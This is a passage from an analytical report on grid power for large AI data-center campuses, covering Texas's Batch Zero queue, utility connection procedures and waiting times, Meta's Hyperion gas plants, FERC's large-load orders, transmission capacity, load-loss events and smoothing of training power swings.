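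That left about 205 GW, so Batch Zero removed 59% of the power in the queue. The remainder was still 2.4 times the record demand for the whole Texas grid. The rules favored projects that had started their studies early, and a duplicate with a finished study could pass. The excluded projects can also apply again in a later batch. Those without a qualifying study averaged 870 MW, compared with 430 MW for the 150 projects that had made the most progress.

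Contracts under the new standards can still add up to improbable totals. AEP Texas, another subsidiary of American Electric Power, reported 41 GW of contracted additions through 2030 that complied with Senate Bill 6. That is almost half of ERCOT's record peak, from one of the state's utilities. According to Data Center Frontier, the company makes the timing depend on available resources. AEP Texas includes upfront construction funding and disclosure of overlapping requests in its criteria, but does not mention a minimum monthly payment like Ohio's in its summary of them.

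In August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of all data centers seeking a grid connection. ERCOT is checking whether projects in Batch Zero meet the entry rules and is inspecting some sites, with a report due on December 10. Projects that fail the check or do not respond will lose their place. A separate review covers water use, public subsidies and other local effects.

### Checking the totals against chips and money

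Chip requirements offer a check on forecasts inflated by duplicate requests, because a company can request power for the same chips at several sites but install them at only one. ERCOT forecasts more than 250 GW of large loads in 2032. If data centers made up 90% of that and had a PUE of 1.4, they would have about 160 GW of IT power. At 2,280 W per chip, the figure for Nvidia's GB300 at Colossus 2, that would supply about 70 million chips, 160 times as many as Colossus 2 had in June 2026. The data centers would cost about $6 trillion at Epoch AI's estimated cost for the Texas sites. Newer chips would change the chip count but would hardly affect the conclusion that the forecast is far too high for one state.

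National projections are more plausible. In its 2026 scenarios, EPRI's *Powering Intelligence* (Blanford, Wilson and colleagues) projects 56 to 132 GW of IT capacity in all US data centers by 2030, up from 35 to 44 GW in 2024. With the same assumptions about PUE and the share of data centers, the 205 GW left in Batch Zero comes to about 130 GW of IT power. Texas alone would nearly match the top of EPRI's range for the entire country, although some of that load would arrive after 2030.

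EPRI counts some announced projects, so duplicates could affect its scenarios too. But through 2028, EPRI's range roughly agrees with Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's 2024 projection. That projection is based on expected shipments of chips and equipment, so duplicate load requests would not inflate it. The agreement is reassuring, though both ranges are wide and the comparison ends two years before 2030.

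Utilities can reply that forecasters have also underestimated data centers. EPRI's new projections are about 60% higher than its 2024 ones, an increase it attributes to record development over the previous 18 months. This revision is a good reason not to discount every forecast by a fixed amount. It doesn't prove that the 2024 projections for 2030 were too low, since the higher figures rest partly on plans. It also does little to justify the Texas forecast, because a 60% increase is small compared with the gap between requests and plausible supply.

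ERCOT considered multiplying its requests by a "realization rate", the share of earlier computing loads that had started up on schedule. It instead recommended planning for the loads that qualify for Batch Zero. This is better than planning for the whole queue, but a realization rate could have corrected for delays and cancellations that Batch Zero's entry rules do not catch.

Others worry about bills, because PJM buys generating capacity in advance to cover its forecast peak, and a forecast that is too high can raise the price for every customer. The Ohio manufacturers say this is already happening. In August 2026, Ohio's utility commission ordered AEP Ohio to protect other customers from data centers' effect on energy prices (PUCO 2026).

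None of these checks rules out a very large single campus. A site with 5 GW of facility power and a PUE of 1.2 would need about 1.8 million GB300 chips, roughly four times the number at Colossus 2 in June. In October 2025, the Texas queue had 80 requests for more than 1 GW each, according to Henry's *Large Load Update*. Even if nearly all of them fail, one of the remaining projects could be large enough to set a record.

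### The effect on a real campus

A developer with land, money and a tenant still has to wait behind speculative requests. According to ABC13, ERCOT's old system was designed for 40 to 50 projects, less than a tenth of the number it had to sort for Batch Zero. Many applications also needed corrections. ERCOT had reviewed 290 dynamic models by August and found only about 18% acceptable at first.

Developers of Batch Zero projects should learn how much power they can have in each year from 2028 to 2032 when ERCOT delivers its study, which as of August was still due in April 2027. Projects that missed Batch Zero must wait for the next batch, planned for around June 2027. For a campus meant to open by 2030, that wait takes up much of the time available for construction.

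The audit has also delayed projects that were almost finished. In August ERCOT paused approvals to energize large data centers and cryptocurrency mines. It listed 17 affected sites that had completed every other step. Their combined peak demand over five years is 6,608 MW, more than that of all the large loads energized by April. The pause would delay Stargate's first buildings in Milam and Shackelford Counties if they rely on the grid and did not get approval before August. The law firm Pillsbury advised developers to treat the audit as a condition for financing and construction schedules as well as for the grid connection.

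A real campus can also benefit from an inflated forecast. If a utility builds lines and substations for five campuses and only two are built, those two may expand sooner. But the spare capacity has to be nearby, and equipment planned in the late 2020s may not be ready by 2030. ERCOT does not expect a final transmission plan from Batch Zero until fall 2027. In Ohio, AEP has given PJM the lower, contracted figure for transmission planning. That reduces the risk that other customers will pay for unused lines, but it will leave less spare capacity for campuses to expand.

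## Obtaining a grid connection: procedure and waiting times

Builders can take a campus from bare ground to 1 GW in two to two and a half years, but the power plants and transmission lines that supply it often take four years or more. How soon a campus can connect therefore depends mostly on whether its utility already has spare capacity.

### A 1 GW connection, step by step

In the United States, a customer applies to the local utility for a grid connection, and each utility has its own procedure. No agency publishes national statistics on waiting times, so the durations below are rough ranges.

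| Step | What happens | Usual duration | Common cause of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application | The customer states its site, its load in each year and its equipment, and pays a fee | 1 to 3 months | Incomplete data or a faulty computer model |
| Load study | Engineers test whether the grid can carry the new load | 3 to 12 months | Backlogs, and restudies when another project withdraws |
| Facilities study | Engineers design the new equipment and estimate its cost and schedule | 3 to 9 months | Changes to the site plan |
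| Cost allocation | The utility and its regulator settle who pays for what | Overlaps with the next step | Disputes over upgrades that other customers also use |
| Service agreement | The customer signs a contract and posts financial security | 2 to 6 months | Minimum payments and exit fees |
| Construction | The utility builds substations, lines and sometimes power plants | 2 to 7 years | Transformers, land for lines, permits, turbines |
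| Energization | The utility connects the campus in blocks | 1 to 4 years to full load | Late equipment on either side |

In the load study, engineers add the campus to a model of the network and simulate the hours of highest demand. They then remove one line, transformer or generator at a time and check that the rest can still carry the load, which is known as the N-1 rule. If the network fails the test, engineers use the facilities study to work out which new equipment would fix it.

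A utility normally charges the customer for the substation and lines that serve only that customer. Charging for upgrades deeper in the network is more contentious because everyone uses them, and utilities often recover the cost through everyone's bills. Generators usually have to pay for such upgrades in advance. Foley & Lardner's *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection* explains that advance payment is harder to arrange for a data center because it may buy its power from a retail utility and have no contract with the grid operator.

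A large grid connection can be quick when conditions are good. For the 1,100 MW request near New Carlisle, the utility planned to start service 26 months after presenting its solution. It needed neither a long transmission line nor a power plant of its own for the project.

A campus can receive its first power years before it receives full power (up to four years under AEP Ohio's contracts). A forecast for the end of 2030 needs the date of full power, or at least the schedule for increasing power between the two dates.

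### The queue for generators

Most reporting on "the interconnection queue" covers power plants waiting to connect. That queue is older and much better documented than the one for large electricity users such as data centers. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that a typical power plant completed in 2023 had requested its connection about five years earlier.

Loads go through a different process from generators. PJM studies generators in groups, and one of the three phases for a recent group ran from December 2025 to June 2026, according to FERC (2026). PJM has no queue for loads. Utilities study their own customers and report the expected demand to PJM for its forecast. For the forecast due in January 2027, PJM requires utilities to ask large customers whether they have made duplicate requests elsewhere, and it expects firm commitments for demand in the near-term years.

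A shortage of generating capacity can delay a load's connection even when all the power lines it needs are in place. Grid operators have to maintain resource adequacy, meaning enough generating capacity to meet demand in all but very rare emergencies. PJM's capacity auction in December 2025 fell about 6.6 GW short of its target for 2027–28. New data centers widen that gap, and the power plants that could close it are waiting in the connection queue for generators, which is slower than the one for loads.

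The effect depends on who owns the power plants. In Louisiana, one utility is responsible for both plants and wires, so it won't promise a gigawatt before it has a plan to generate it. In most of PJM, independent companies decide whether to build plants. A utility there can connect a campus without knowing where the power will come from, and the shortage raises prices and reduces reserves for everyone.

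PJM's independent market monitor wanted the grid operator to be able to make large loads wait until enough generation and transmission was in place. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission and wholesale power markets, denied the monitor's complaint. PJM's board preferred to let large loads connect if they brought their own capacity or accepted power cuts. FERC rejected most of that plan too, because it intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*).

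PJM is also trying to add supply faster. It proposed an expedited track for up to 10 large generators a year, and its July 2026 report to FERC described a "backstop" procurement to secure capacity that the market had not delivered. Neither is likely to add much capacity by 2030 unless developers already have sites and turbines.

### Why utility planning is slow

Utilities in many states prepare an integrated resource plan every few years, which forecasts demand over a decade or more and compares ways to meet that demand. The utility then asks the state regulator to approve each large plant or line, and opponents can question the need, the cost and the alternatives. Most construction begins only after approval.

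Entergy Louisiana began work on its 2023 plan in 2021 and presented it to regulators in May 2023. According to Entergy (2026), the plan projected shortages of capacity and energy from 2027, even without demand from Meta, which announced its Louisiana campus in December 2024. Preparing the plan took about as long as Amazon needed to get New Carlisle from groundbreaking to 1 GW.

The caution is reasonable because a utility's other customers may have to pay for the gas plant and transmission line if the data center leaves. A gas plant can run for 30 years or more and a transmission line for longer, while AI companies replace their chips after a few years and can change their plans even sooner. Regulators can shorten the hearings, but this shifts some of the risk of a bad decision onto the other customers.

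### Hyperion and Entergy Louisiana

Meta's Hyperion campus in Richland Parish, Louisiana, is the best-documented case of a utility building power plants for one AI campus.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2024 | A company called Laidley approaches the parish about a data center |
| October 30, 2024 | Entergy asks regulators to approve three gas plants, 2,262 MW in total |
| December 2024 | Meta announces the campus |
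| August 20, 2025 | Regulators approve the plants |
| March 27, 2026 | Entergy and Meta announce seven more plants, over 5,200 MW in total |
| April 15, 2026 | Regulators agree to fast-track the seven plants |
| December 16, 2026 | Scheduled vote on the seven plants |
| Late 2028 | Expected opening of the first two plants |
| End of 2029 | Expected opening of the third plant |

Power Magazine reported in 2024 that Laidley's project would cost at least $5 billion. Entergy filed its application about three months after Laidley approached the parish. Entergy estimated that the three plants would cost $3.2 billion (S&P Global, 2024).

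Approval of Entergy's plants for Meta's data center took less than ten months, which is fast for a project of this size. The Sierra Club hired an expert, Glick (2025), to examine whether Entergy had shown a need for the plants and whether Meta was covering their full cost. Entergy and its supporters reached a settlement and asked the Louisiana Public Service Commission to approve it directly, arguing that more proceedings would "only cause needless delay". The commission did so over objections from environmental, consumer and industrial groups, according to S&P Global's *Louisiana regulators approve new Entergy infrastructure for $10 bil Meta data center* (2025).

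Construction takes longer than approval. Entergy expects the two plants in Richland Parish to open 40 months after the approval, and the third, near New Orleans, up to a year later. The total time from application to power would be a little over four years for the first two plants and five for the third.

The campus may be ready before the plants. Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* projects 1,632 MW of IT power in the first quarter of 2028. At a PUE of about 1.2, the campus would draw about 2 GW in total, which is the load the first three plants are meant to support. None of the three will be open by then, so for most of 2028 Entergy would have to supply Hyperion from existing plants and purchases, in a period for which it had already forecast shortages. If it can't, the campus will have to grow more slowly than Epoch projects or find temporary power of its own.

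The second agreement is much larger. Besides the seven plants, Entergy plans batteries at three locations and about 240 miles of 500,000-volt lines, all at Meta's expense. Meta says the campus could grow to 5 GW, but describes Entergy's filing as "one of several factors" needed for an expansion, so Meta has the option to expand to 5 GW but hasn't committed to it.

Together, all ten plants would have 7.5 GW of capacity and cost nearly $11 billion, according to Blum (2026), in *Meta orders 10 gas-fired power plants for its Hyperion AI campus*. Critics told Blum that other customers could have to pay for the plants if Meta needs less power when its 15-year contract ends. The cost estimate may also be too low. Hawkins (2026), in *Entergy's Meta gas plant costs soar as utility seeks approval*, reported that one of the plants is already over its original budget.

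Louisiana has sped up its reviews for projects like this one. Under a December 2025 rule known as the "lightning directive", a utility no longer has to test the market to show that its new plant is the cheapest and most reliable choice. The commission voted 4–1 in April to use the fast track for the seven plants, and critics complained that doing so would also skip a judge's usual recommendation (WBRZ, *PSC votes 4-1 to fast-track Entergy's proposal for billions in energy investments*, 2026). In August the commission voted 3–1 against letting opponents subpoena Meta's figures on jobs and power demand (McEwen, *Louisiana PSC kills ruling*, 2026). Outsiders therefore have little evidence about how much of the 5 GW Meta expects to use.

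Even the fast track takes almost nine months from announcement to vote, and it could take longer because local groups have asked a judge to stop the December vote. They say the commission adopted the fast track without telling the public (Hawkins 2026, *Groups ask judge to halt Louisiana PSC vote*).

If the vote goes ahead and the seven plants take as long to build as the first three, they would open between April 2030 and April 2031. Entergy's timetable for construction jobs runs until 2031. If half of the new capacity is ready at the end of 2030, Entergy would have about 4.9 GW of the planned 7.5 GW. The same share of the 5 GW campus would be a little over 3 GW, or about 2.6 GW of IT power, which would make Hyperion a strong candidate for the largest campus in 2030.

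### The federal rule that FERC did not write

On October 23, 2025, US Energy Secretary Chris Wright directed FERC to write a national rule for connecting loads of 20 MW or more. His proposal included standard studies, deposits and withdrawal penalties, and would have made large loads pay for all the network upgrades they cause. He wanted final action by the end of April 2026.

The proposal raised a legal problem because FERC had historically left the connection of loads to the states. PJM (2025) also objected on practical grounds, warning that a uniform, centralized process would add costs and complications likely to undermine the goal of "speed to market".

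FERC did not issue the rule. On June 18, 2026, it instead ordered each of the six regional grid operators under its jurisdiction to defend its existing terms for large loads or propose new ones within 60 days. FERC listed five areas for reform:

- faster applications and studies for transmission service
- protection against shifting costs to other customers
- terms for data centers that share a site with a power plant
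- new services for loads that can limit their use of the grid
- a process for studying power plants built near the loads they serve

The orders did not change any rules by themselves, and FERC told grid operators to protect existing deals. To protect other customers, FERC wants large-load customers to sign agreements that set a minimum payment toward the transmission system. In its order to PJM, FERC (2026) suggested a threshold of 50 MW at one site instead of Wright's 20 MW. FERC left Wright's docket open, so a national rule is still possible.

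Five of the six operators responded on November 16, according to *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration* (Patel, 2026). That was about 150 days after the orders, which matches the original 60 days plus the 90-day extension that FERC had offered.

PJM has proposed the largest change. It wants to study generators and large loads together and cut the process from two years to one, with stricter financial requirements at an earlier stage. It has asked FERC for a decision within 120 days, by mid-March 2027 (PJM Inside Lines, *PJM Plan Would Cut Interconnection Process Time in Half*, 2026). John Miller of the corporate energy buyers' trade association argues that the combined queue would slow both new plants and new customers (Miller, *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions*, 2026).

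The reforms will probably have little effect on the largest campus of 2030. Even if PJM is right, its plan would shorten the studies by a year but not the construction. The orders also don't apply in Texas, most of the Southeast or much of the West, so they would not affect OpenAI's site in Georgia or SpaceX's in Arizona. Hyperion is in one of the six operators' territories, but its agreements with Entergy are the kind of deal that FERC wants to protect.

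### Waiting times in four places

| Grid | Procedure for a large load | Waiting time |
|---|---|---|
| ERCOT (Texas) | Group studies, under the state's new standards for loads of 75 MW or more | First results due in April 2027, with power allocated for each year from 2028 to 2032 |
| PJM | The local utility studies the request; a joint study with generators awaits FERC's decision | Depends on the utility; 26 months planned at New Carlisle |
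| Dominion (Virginia) | Three contracts, for engineering, construction and electric service | Up to seven years for sites above 100 MW, as of 2024 |
| Ireland | New data centers must bring their own generation or storage | No new connections around Dublin until 2028 |

Waits can vary widely within PJM's territory, as Dominion and New Carlisle show. Northern Virginia has more data centers than anywhere else in the world, and by 2022 they had used up much of the spare transmission capacity. The seven-year figure for Dominion comes from an August 2024 Bloomberg report. The wait may have changed since then, but Dominion's contracted demand has kept growing.

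Ireland is an extreme case. Its peak demand is only about 6 GW, so a 1 GW campus would increase it by a sixth. The grid operator, EirGrid, effectively stopped accepting new data centers around Dublin several years ago. In December 2025 the country's regulator decided that new data centers could connect if they provided generation or storage matching their demand, on site or nearby, but developers still have to wait for a connection.

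### Is power really a bottleneck?

Epoch AI argued in December 2025 that power would constrain US AI development less than most people thought. US electricity supply had hardly grown for two decades, mainly because demand hadn't grown. The country could add supply from gas plants and from solar panels with batteries, and it could use existing plants better if data centers cut their demand in the few hours of highest load. Some of these options are expensive, but power is only about a tenth of the cost of an AI data center, so AI companies can pay far more for it than other customers can.

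Hyperion's costs support this. Epoch estimates the campus's capital cost at $61.8 billion as of early 2028, or about $12 billion a year spread over five years. If the campus draws 1.4 GW on average and pays $60 per megawatt-hour, its electricity costs about $0.7 billion a year, so doubling the price would raise the combined annual cost by about 6%. Leaving the finished campus idle for a year would waste more money than all ten gas plants are estimated to cost.

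Grid operators are more worried. PJM says that generation and transmission aren't being added fast enough to keep up with large loads. At a FERC conference in October 2026, a PJM manager also said that data centers use almost as much power in spring and fall as in summer, which makes it harder to keep the grid reliable in seasons when demand used to be low (PJM Inside Lines' *PJM, FERC Focus on Large Load Challenges at Tech Conference* (2026)). Some delays can't be avoided by spending more. GE Vernova, a leading maker of large gas turbines, said in December 2025 that it had sold out its production through 2028.

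PJM and Epoch are partly answering different questions. PJM has to supply 67 million people reliably, even in the worst hour of the year, while Epoch asked whether AI companies can find enough power somewhere in the country. Epoch has the better argument on that question. Its own records also show that power delayed the start of Meta's Prometheus tents by months rather than years. But a company that wants 3 GW on a single campus has fewer options, because it can't split the demand among three utilities with spare capacity. For a campus that size, the four to five years at Hyperion are a better guide than the 26 months at New Carlisle.

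A developer can generate some of its power on site until the grid connection is ready and then keep the plants as backup, as xAI did with some of its turbines at Colossus 1. For Prometheus, Meta signed a ten-year deal for two 200 MW off-grid gas plants, which were nearly complete about a year after construction began. In *Meta's Data Center Strategy and the Mad Max Phase*, Cleanview counted about 2 GW of on-site generation running at all US data centers in 2026 and expected 3 GW by the end of the year, which is about what a single 3 GW campus would need.

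### The deadline for drawing 3 GW in 2030

Counting back from December 31, 2030, gives the latest date by which a campus must have applied for a grid connection. The threshold here is 3 GW at the meter, or 2.1 to 2.5 GW of IT power.

| Source of power | Time needed | Latest start |
|---|---|---|
| New utility plants and lines, at Hyperion's pace | 4.2 to 5.2 years from the utility's filing | Filing between October 2025 and October 2026 |
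| Texas grid | A place in ERCOT's first group study | July 2026 |
| Dominion, at the 2024 waiting time | Up to 7 years | End of 2023 |
| On-site gas, at the pace of Colossus 2 | 2.9 years from groundbreaking | Early 2028 |

The customer has to approach the utility some months before the utility can file with its regulator. A campus that depends on new plants and lines therefore had to approach its utility by about the middle of 2026, and the end of 2025 would have been safer. These dates are somewhat generous for a 3 GW campus, because Hyperion's first stage was smaller than that. In Texas, a project that has to wait for the second group study would have about two and a half years left to build any new lines.

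A developer who applies now can still reach 3 GW in 2030 by finding a site where the grid already has that much unused capacity, which is rare, or by generating the power on site. The early 2028 date for reaching 3 GW with on-site power assumes that turbines are available on demand and that construction continues at the fastest pace on record until the campus is more than twice the size Colossus 2 had reached by November 2026. At a more typical pace, the campus would take five and a half to six years to build, so it would have had to break ground by mid-2025 to reach 3 GW in 2030.

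A claim of 3 GW or more by 2030 is therefore much less credible if the developer had not applied for grid service by mid-2026 and cannot show signed turbine orders. Hyperion's expansion narrowly meets that deadline. OpenAI's Georgia site has a utility to supply it, but the utility's delivery schedule is too slow for 3 GW in 2030. The chances of SpaceX's Arizona campus reaching 3 GW by then depend on how many turbines the company can get.

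## Checking what the transmission network can deliver to one site

Few places have several gigawatts of unused grid capacity, because every line and transformer has a limit and the grid must keep working when one of them fails. Arithmetic gives the minimum number of lines a campus needs, but the actual number is often higher because the surrounding network also has to carry power from the generators to those lines.

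### What one line can carry

Large transmission lines carry alternating current on three sets of wires, called phases. The power of such a line is:

power = √3 × voltage between phases × current

At 345,000 volts and 3,000 amperes, this comes to about 1.8 gigavolt-amperes (GVA). A gigavolt-ampere equals a gigawatt when voltage and current rise and fall exactly together. Data centers come close to that, so the calculations below treat the two units as equal.

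Heat sets the limit on short lines. Current warms the wires, which expand and sag toward the ground. On longer lines, voltage becomes a problem before heat does. The most that a line can carry is:

power = V₁ × V₂ × sin δ / X

V₁ and V₂ are the voltages at the two ends, and δ is the angle by which one end's voltage wave lags behind the other's. X is the line's reactance, its opposition to alternating current, which grows with length. In theory a line could operate at an angle of 90 degrees, where the sine is 1 and the power is at its maximum, but a small disturbance could then make the system unstable. Planners usually stop at 44.5 degrees, where the line carries about 70% of that maximum, or at the point where the voltage has dropped by 5% along the line, whichever comes first.

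Iowa State University's *Discussion of Legacy, 765 kV and HVDC Bulk Transmission* (2025), a set of slides from the Midwestern grid operator MISO, gives the surge impedance loading of a typical line as 429 MW at 345 kV, 936 MW at 500 kV and 2,435 MW at 765 kV. A line can safely carry a multiple of this loading that depends only on the line's length, about 2.7 times at 60 miles and 1.3 times at 200 miles.

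| One circuit | Heat limit | Safe load at 60 miles | Safe load at 200 miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 345 kV | 1.79 GVA | 1.17 GW | 0.56 GW |
| 500 kV | 2.74 GVA | 2.55 GW | 1.22 GW |
| 765 kV | 6.63 GVA | 6.63 GW | 3.17 GW |

A 345 kV line therefore loses more than two-thirds of its capacity over 200 miles. Planners can recover some of the lost capacity with capacitors and other equipment that supports the voltage along the line.

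Direct current avoids the problem because heat determines how much power a direct-current line can carry for the first several hundred miles, and the heat limit doesn't change with length. But the converter stations for a 6 GW line cost about $3.3 billion. Direct current is cheaper than a 765 kV line only beyond 250 to 400 miles, according to MISO's estimates.

### How many circuits a campus needs

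The number of circuits needed to carry the load is the campus's facility power divided by the capacity of one circuit, rounded up. The N-1 rule requires one more, so that the campus can keep running at full power after losing a circuit. A 5 GW campus close to its power source needs three 345 kV circuits to carry the load, or four under the N-1 rule.

| Facility power | 345 kV, short / 200 miles | 500 kV, short / 200 miles | 765 kV, short / 200 miles |
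|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GW | 2 / 3 | 2 / 2 | 2 / 2 |
| 2 GW | 3 / 5 | 2 / 3 | 2 / 2 |
| 5 GW | 4 / 10 | 3 / 6 | 2 / 3 |

*Number of circuits, including one spare.*

Two circuits often share a row of towers, and one accident can bring down both. ERCOT's planning rules treat the loss of both as a single failure if the circuits share towers for half a mile or more. Four 345 kV circuits on two rows of towers would be too few for 5 GW, because losing one row would leave only 3.6 GW. The campus would need at least five circuits, or six if the utility builds them in pairs.

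Planners also have to consider losing up to two extra-high-voltage lines (Tackett, 2023, *Discussion of Legacy, 765 kV, and HVDC Bulk Transmission*), so relying on one or two very large lines is risky. A 5 GW campus supplied by two 765 kV circuits could lose its whole supply if one failed while the other was out for repair. The risk is smaller where a region already has a network of 765 kV lines.

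Real connections can have many more lines than the minimum. For the 1,100 MW request near New Carlisle, the utility planned 12 short lines from two stations, although two 345 kV circuits would be enough, including one as a spare. The extra lines probably feed separate substations on the site.

A campus also needs spare transformers. If each were rated at 500 MVA, a 5 GW campus would need ten to carry its load and at least one more in case of a failure. An undersized substation can limit a campus's power even when the lines have plenty of capacity, as the first substation did at Stargate Abilene.

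The count also assumes that the circuits share the load evenly, but current divides according to the reactance of each path. One line can therefore reach its limit while another still has spare capacity, and a weak line far from the campus can limit what the campus receives. Engineers look for such lines in the connection study.

### What happens when a campus suddenly disconnects

The grid also has to keep working if the campus suddenly disconnects. Power plants must match demand from moment to moment. If several gigawatts of demand disappear, the generators speed up, which raises the grid's frequency above its normal 60 hertz. Voltage also rises because the lines are carrying less power. Large enough changes can damage equipment or cause power plants and other customers to disconnect.

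Grid operators have long planned for losing a large power plant, but suddenly losing a similar amount of demand is a newer problem. On July 10, 2024, about 1,500 MW of data-center load in northern Virginia dropped off the grid after a fault on one 230 kV line. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid, explains how a minor fault had such a large effect in its *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*.

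A device that protects the line from lightning had failed. Automatic switches tried to reconnect the line three times from each end, which caused six short circuits in 82 seconds. Each lasted less than 0.07 seconds and cut the local voltage to between 25% and 40% of normal. The grid's protection worked correctly each time.

The data centers' own equipment disconnected them from the grid. At many sites, it counted voltage dips and switched the site to backup power after three within a minute. About 1,260 MW of load disconnected at the third dip and stayed off the grid for hours because staff had to reconnect it by hand. The frequency rose to 60.047 hertz and the voltage to 107% of normal, neither of which was dangerous.

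A much larger event followed on July 22, 2026, when another 230 kV line failed in northern Virginia at 7:56 a.m. and data centers drawing 2,970 MW switched to backup generators. The drop in demand raised the voltage, which caused another 1,099 MW of load to disconnect. According to PJM, total demand on its grid fell by about 3,800 MW, the largest such drop in its history. Operators restored the balance within nine minutes, and the grid had no significant reliability problems.

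That is roughly the load of a campus with 3 GW of IT power. The event is evidence that a grid as large as the eastern one can survive losing such a campus, at least under the conditions of that morning, when PJM's demand was about 100 GW. It is weaker evidence for Texas, whose grid is smaller and largely separate. *ERCOT Large Load Loss/Reduction Events 2020-2024* (Gravois, 2025) describes a night in December 2022 when a fault in West Texas cut demand by about 1,560 MW, mostly at oil and gas sites and other ordinary customers. The grid's frequency rose to 60.235 hertz, an increase five times as large as the one in Virginia after a similar loss.

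If the effect grew in proportion, losing a 5 GW campus in Texas would raise the frequency by about 0.75 hertz. The actual rise would depend on which power plants were running and how they responded. GridMonitor's *09/19/2025 ERCOT LLWG Meeting Summary* (2025) reports that ERCOT was already studying faults that could remove more than 2,600 MW of data centers and cryptocurrency mines at once.

### Rules for staying connected

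Ride-through rules require a customer to stay connected during short disturbances. Texas approved such rules for large computing loads on July 9, 2026, and they took effect on August 1. ERCOT's *PUCT Report* (2026) gives the minimum times:

| Voltage, as a share of normal | Time the site must stay connected |
|---|---|
| Above 110%, up to 120% | 1 second |
| 90 to 110% | Indefinitely |
| 80 to 90% | 2 seconds |
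| 50 to 80% | 0.5 seconds |
| 35 to 50% | 0.25 seconds |
| Below 35% | 0.15 seconds |

A site may reduce its draw during a deep dip, but it must return to at least 90% of its earlier level within two seconds of the voltage recovering. Batteries can keep the computers running in the meantime. Each of the six dips in Virginia in 2024, taken alone, was short enough that these rules would have required a site to stay connected.

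A site that fails has 90 days to find the cause, another 90 to propose a fix and 180 to carry it out. ERCOT can order it to disconnect sooner if it poses an imminent risk. The rules exempt sites that were running by November 14, 2025, and some that had signed their agreements by then. An exempt site loses its exemption if it later makes a change large enough to need a large-load study, so a campus that keeps growing toward several gigawatts will probably have to comply.

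Industrial customers argued that ERCOT had no authority to impose such requirements and wanted them to be called "guidance" instead. The Data Center Coalition, a trade group, sought looser thresholds and a later cutoff date for exemptions, with Google's support. Opponents also questioned whether the necessary technology was available.

National rules are less advanced. In May 2026, NERC issued its highest level of alert, which asks grid companies to take seven actions on computing loads. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) attributes the alert to load losses and oscillations that happen within seconds, too fast for operators to respond. The actions are not mandatory, and companies face no penalty for skipping them, according to Morgan Lewis' *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers from Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026).

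As of August 2026, data centers were not subject to NERC's standards. NERC has proposed registering operators with 20 MW or more at one high-voltage connection, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NERC Signals Rare Level 3 Alert on Large Loads and Data Centers* (2026). FERC has ordered NERC to submit a first set of enforceable standards by the end of 2026, but PJM does not expect the ride-through requirements until 2027. A draft NERC paper recommends the Texas rules as the starting point, according to Texas RE's *Large Load Risk*.

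These rules are more likely to change how companies build a large campus than to stop them from building one. Batteries and better controls cost little compared with the chips, and a utility can more safely connect a 3 GW campus that stays online during faults than several smaller ones that all disconnect at the same time.

### Why training makes power swing

A training run can also disturb the grid when operating normally. The chips draw nearly full power while calculating, but their draw can fall close to idle while they exchange results at the end of each step. Since they all wait for one another, their power draw rises and falls together. The same happens when they pause to save a copy of the model.

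Choukse, Warrier and colleagues at Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia analyzed these swings in *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (2025), using measurements from a large training job on Nvidia H100 chips. They found that most of the variation was between 0.2 and 3 hertz, or cycles of about a third of a second to five seconds.

Power swings grow with the number of chips. Meta reported swings of tens of megawatts while training Llama 3 on a cluster of 24,000 chips with about 30 MW of IT capacity, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI Training Load Fluctuations at Gigawatt Scale*. Based on the International Energy Agency's figure of more than half of rated capacity, a campus with 1 GW of IT power running a single job would have swings above 500 MW.

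Repeated power swings are dangerous if they match a natural frequency of the grid, because the oscillations can then build up. Long transmission lines between regions have natural frequencies below 1 hertz, and neighboring power plants can oscillate against each other at about 1 to 2.5 hertz. Both ranges overlap with the frequencies measured in the training job's power swings. The shafts of large turbines respond at 7 hertz and above. The training job caused less variation at those frequencies, but prolonged vibration there can damage the shafts.

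In January 2019, a faulty power plant in Florida caused oscillations across the eastern grid, although its output swung by only about 200 MW. The oscillations stopped when operators shut down the plant. The incident did little harm, but a gigawatt campus could produce a larger swing if its owner did nothing to smooth its power use.

A campus that runs only on its own generators keeps its swings in power demand off the public grid. But it has fewer machines than the grid to absorb them, so it may need more smoothing.

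### Smoothing the swings

Some utilities limit how quickly a customer's power may change and how far it may vary within a second or so. Choukse and colleagues compared three ways to stay within these limits.

In the software method, a program called Firefly monitors each chip and runs unneeded matrix multiplications when the chip's activity drops. It can hold power at up to 100% of the chip's rating and slows training by less than 5%, but it wastes energy and occupies ordinary processors. An error in the extra calculations can also crash the training job.

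Nvidia built a similar function into its GB200 chips. The operator sets a minimum power level and a maximum rate of change, and the chip burns extra power when its workload draws less than the minimum. In a simulation based on the measured training job, a minimum of 90% of rated power increased energy use by 10.5%. With that minimum, a chip's power can still vary by 20% of its rating, from 90% to brief peaks of 110%. If a utility allowed a 100 MW job to vary by only 10 MW, this function alone would not be enough.

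Energy storage wastes less energy. It charges while the chips exchange data and discharges while they calculate, which can also lower the peak draw. The researchers prefer to put storage in the racks and use the chips' own controls for the start and end of a job, because storage alone would have to be very large to handle those periods.

Nvidia has since put capacitors in the power supplies of its GB300 racks. *How New GB300 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for AI* reports that they lowered the average peak draw from the grid by 30% in the company's test. They hold 65 joules per chip, enough to run a 1,400 W chip for only about 0.05 seconds. They can absorb fast spikes, but smoothing swings that last seconds still requires a minimum power level or batteries.

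A battery for this purpose must deliver a lot of power but does not need to store much energy. Filling a 500 MW gap for five seconds takes about 0.7 MWh. Smoothing is therefore a manageable cost for a gigawatt campus and has little effect on its largest training run. A 5% slowdown would lower the utilization assumed earlier from 35% to about 33%, and storage or a minimum power level should slow training less than that.

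### Caps on the size of one site

Some grid authorities have considered limiting the size of a connection. ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, defended a 1 GW limit in February 2025 as necessary for reliability, while Google proposed deleting it. ERCOT's *TAC Report* (2025) says the value came from an existing study and that ERCOT was willing to revisit it after new studies. The proposal containing the limit would also require the grid to remain stable, without cutting off other customers, after losing any one large load.

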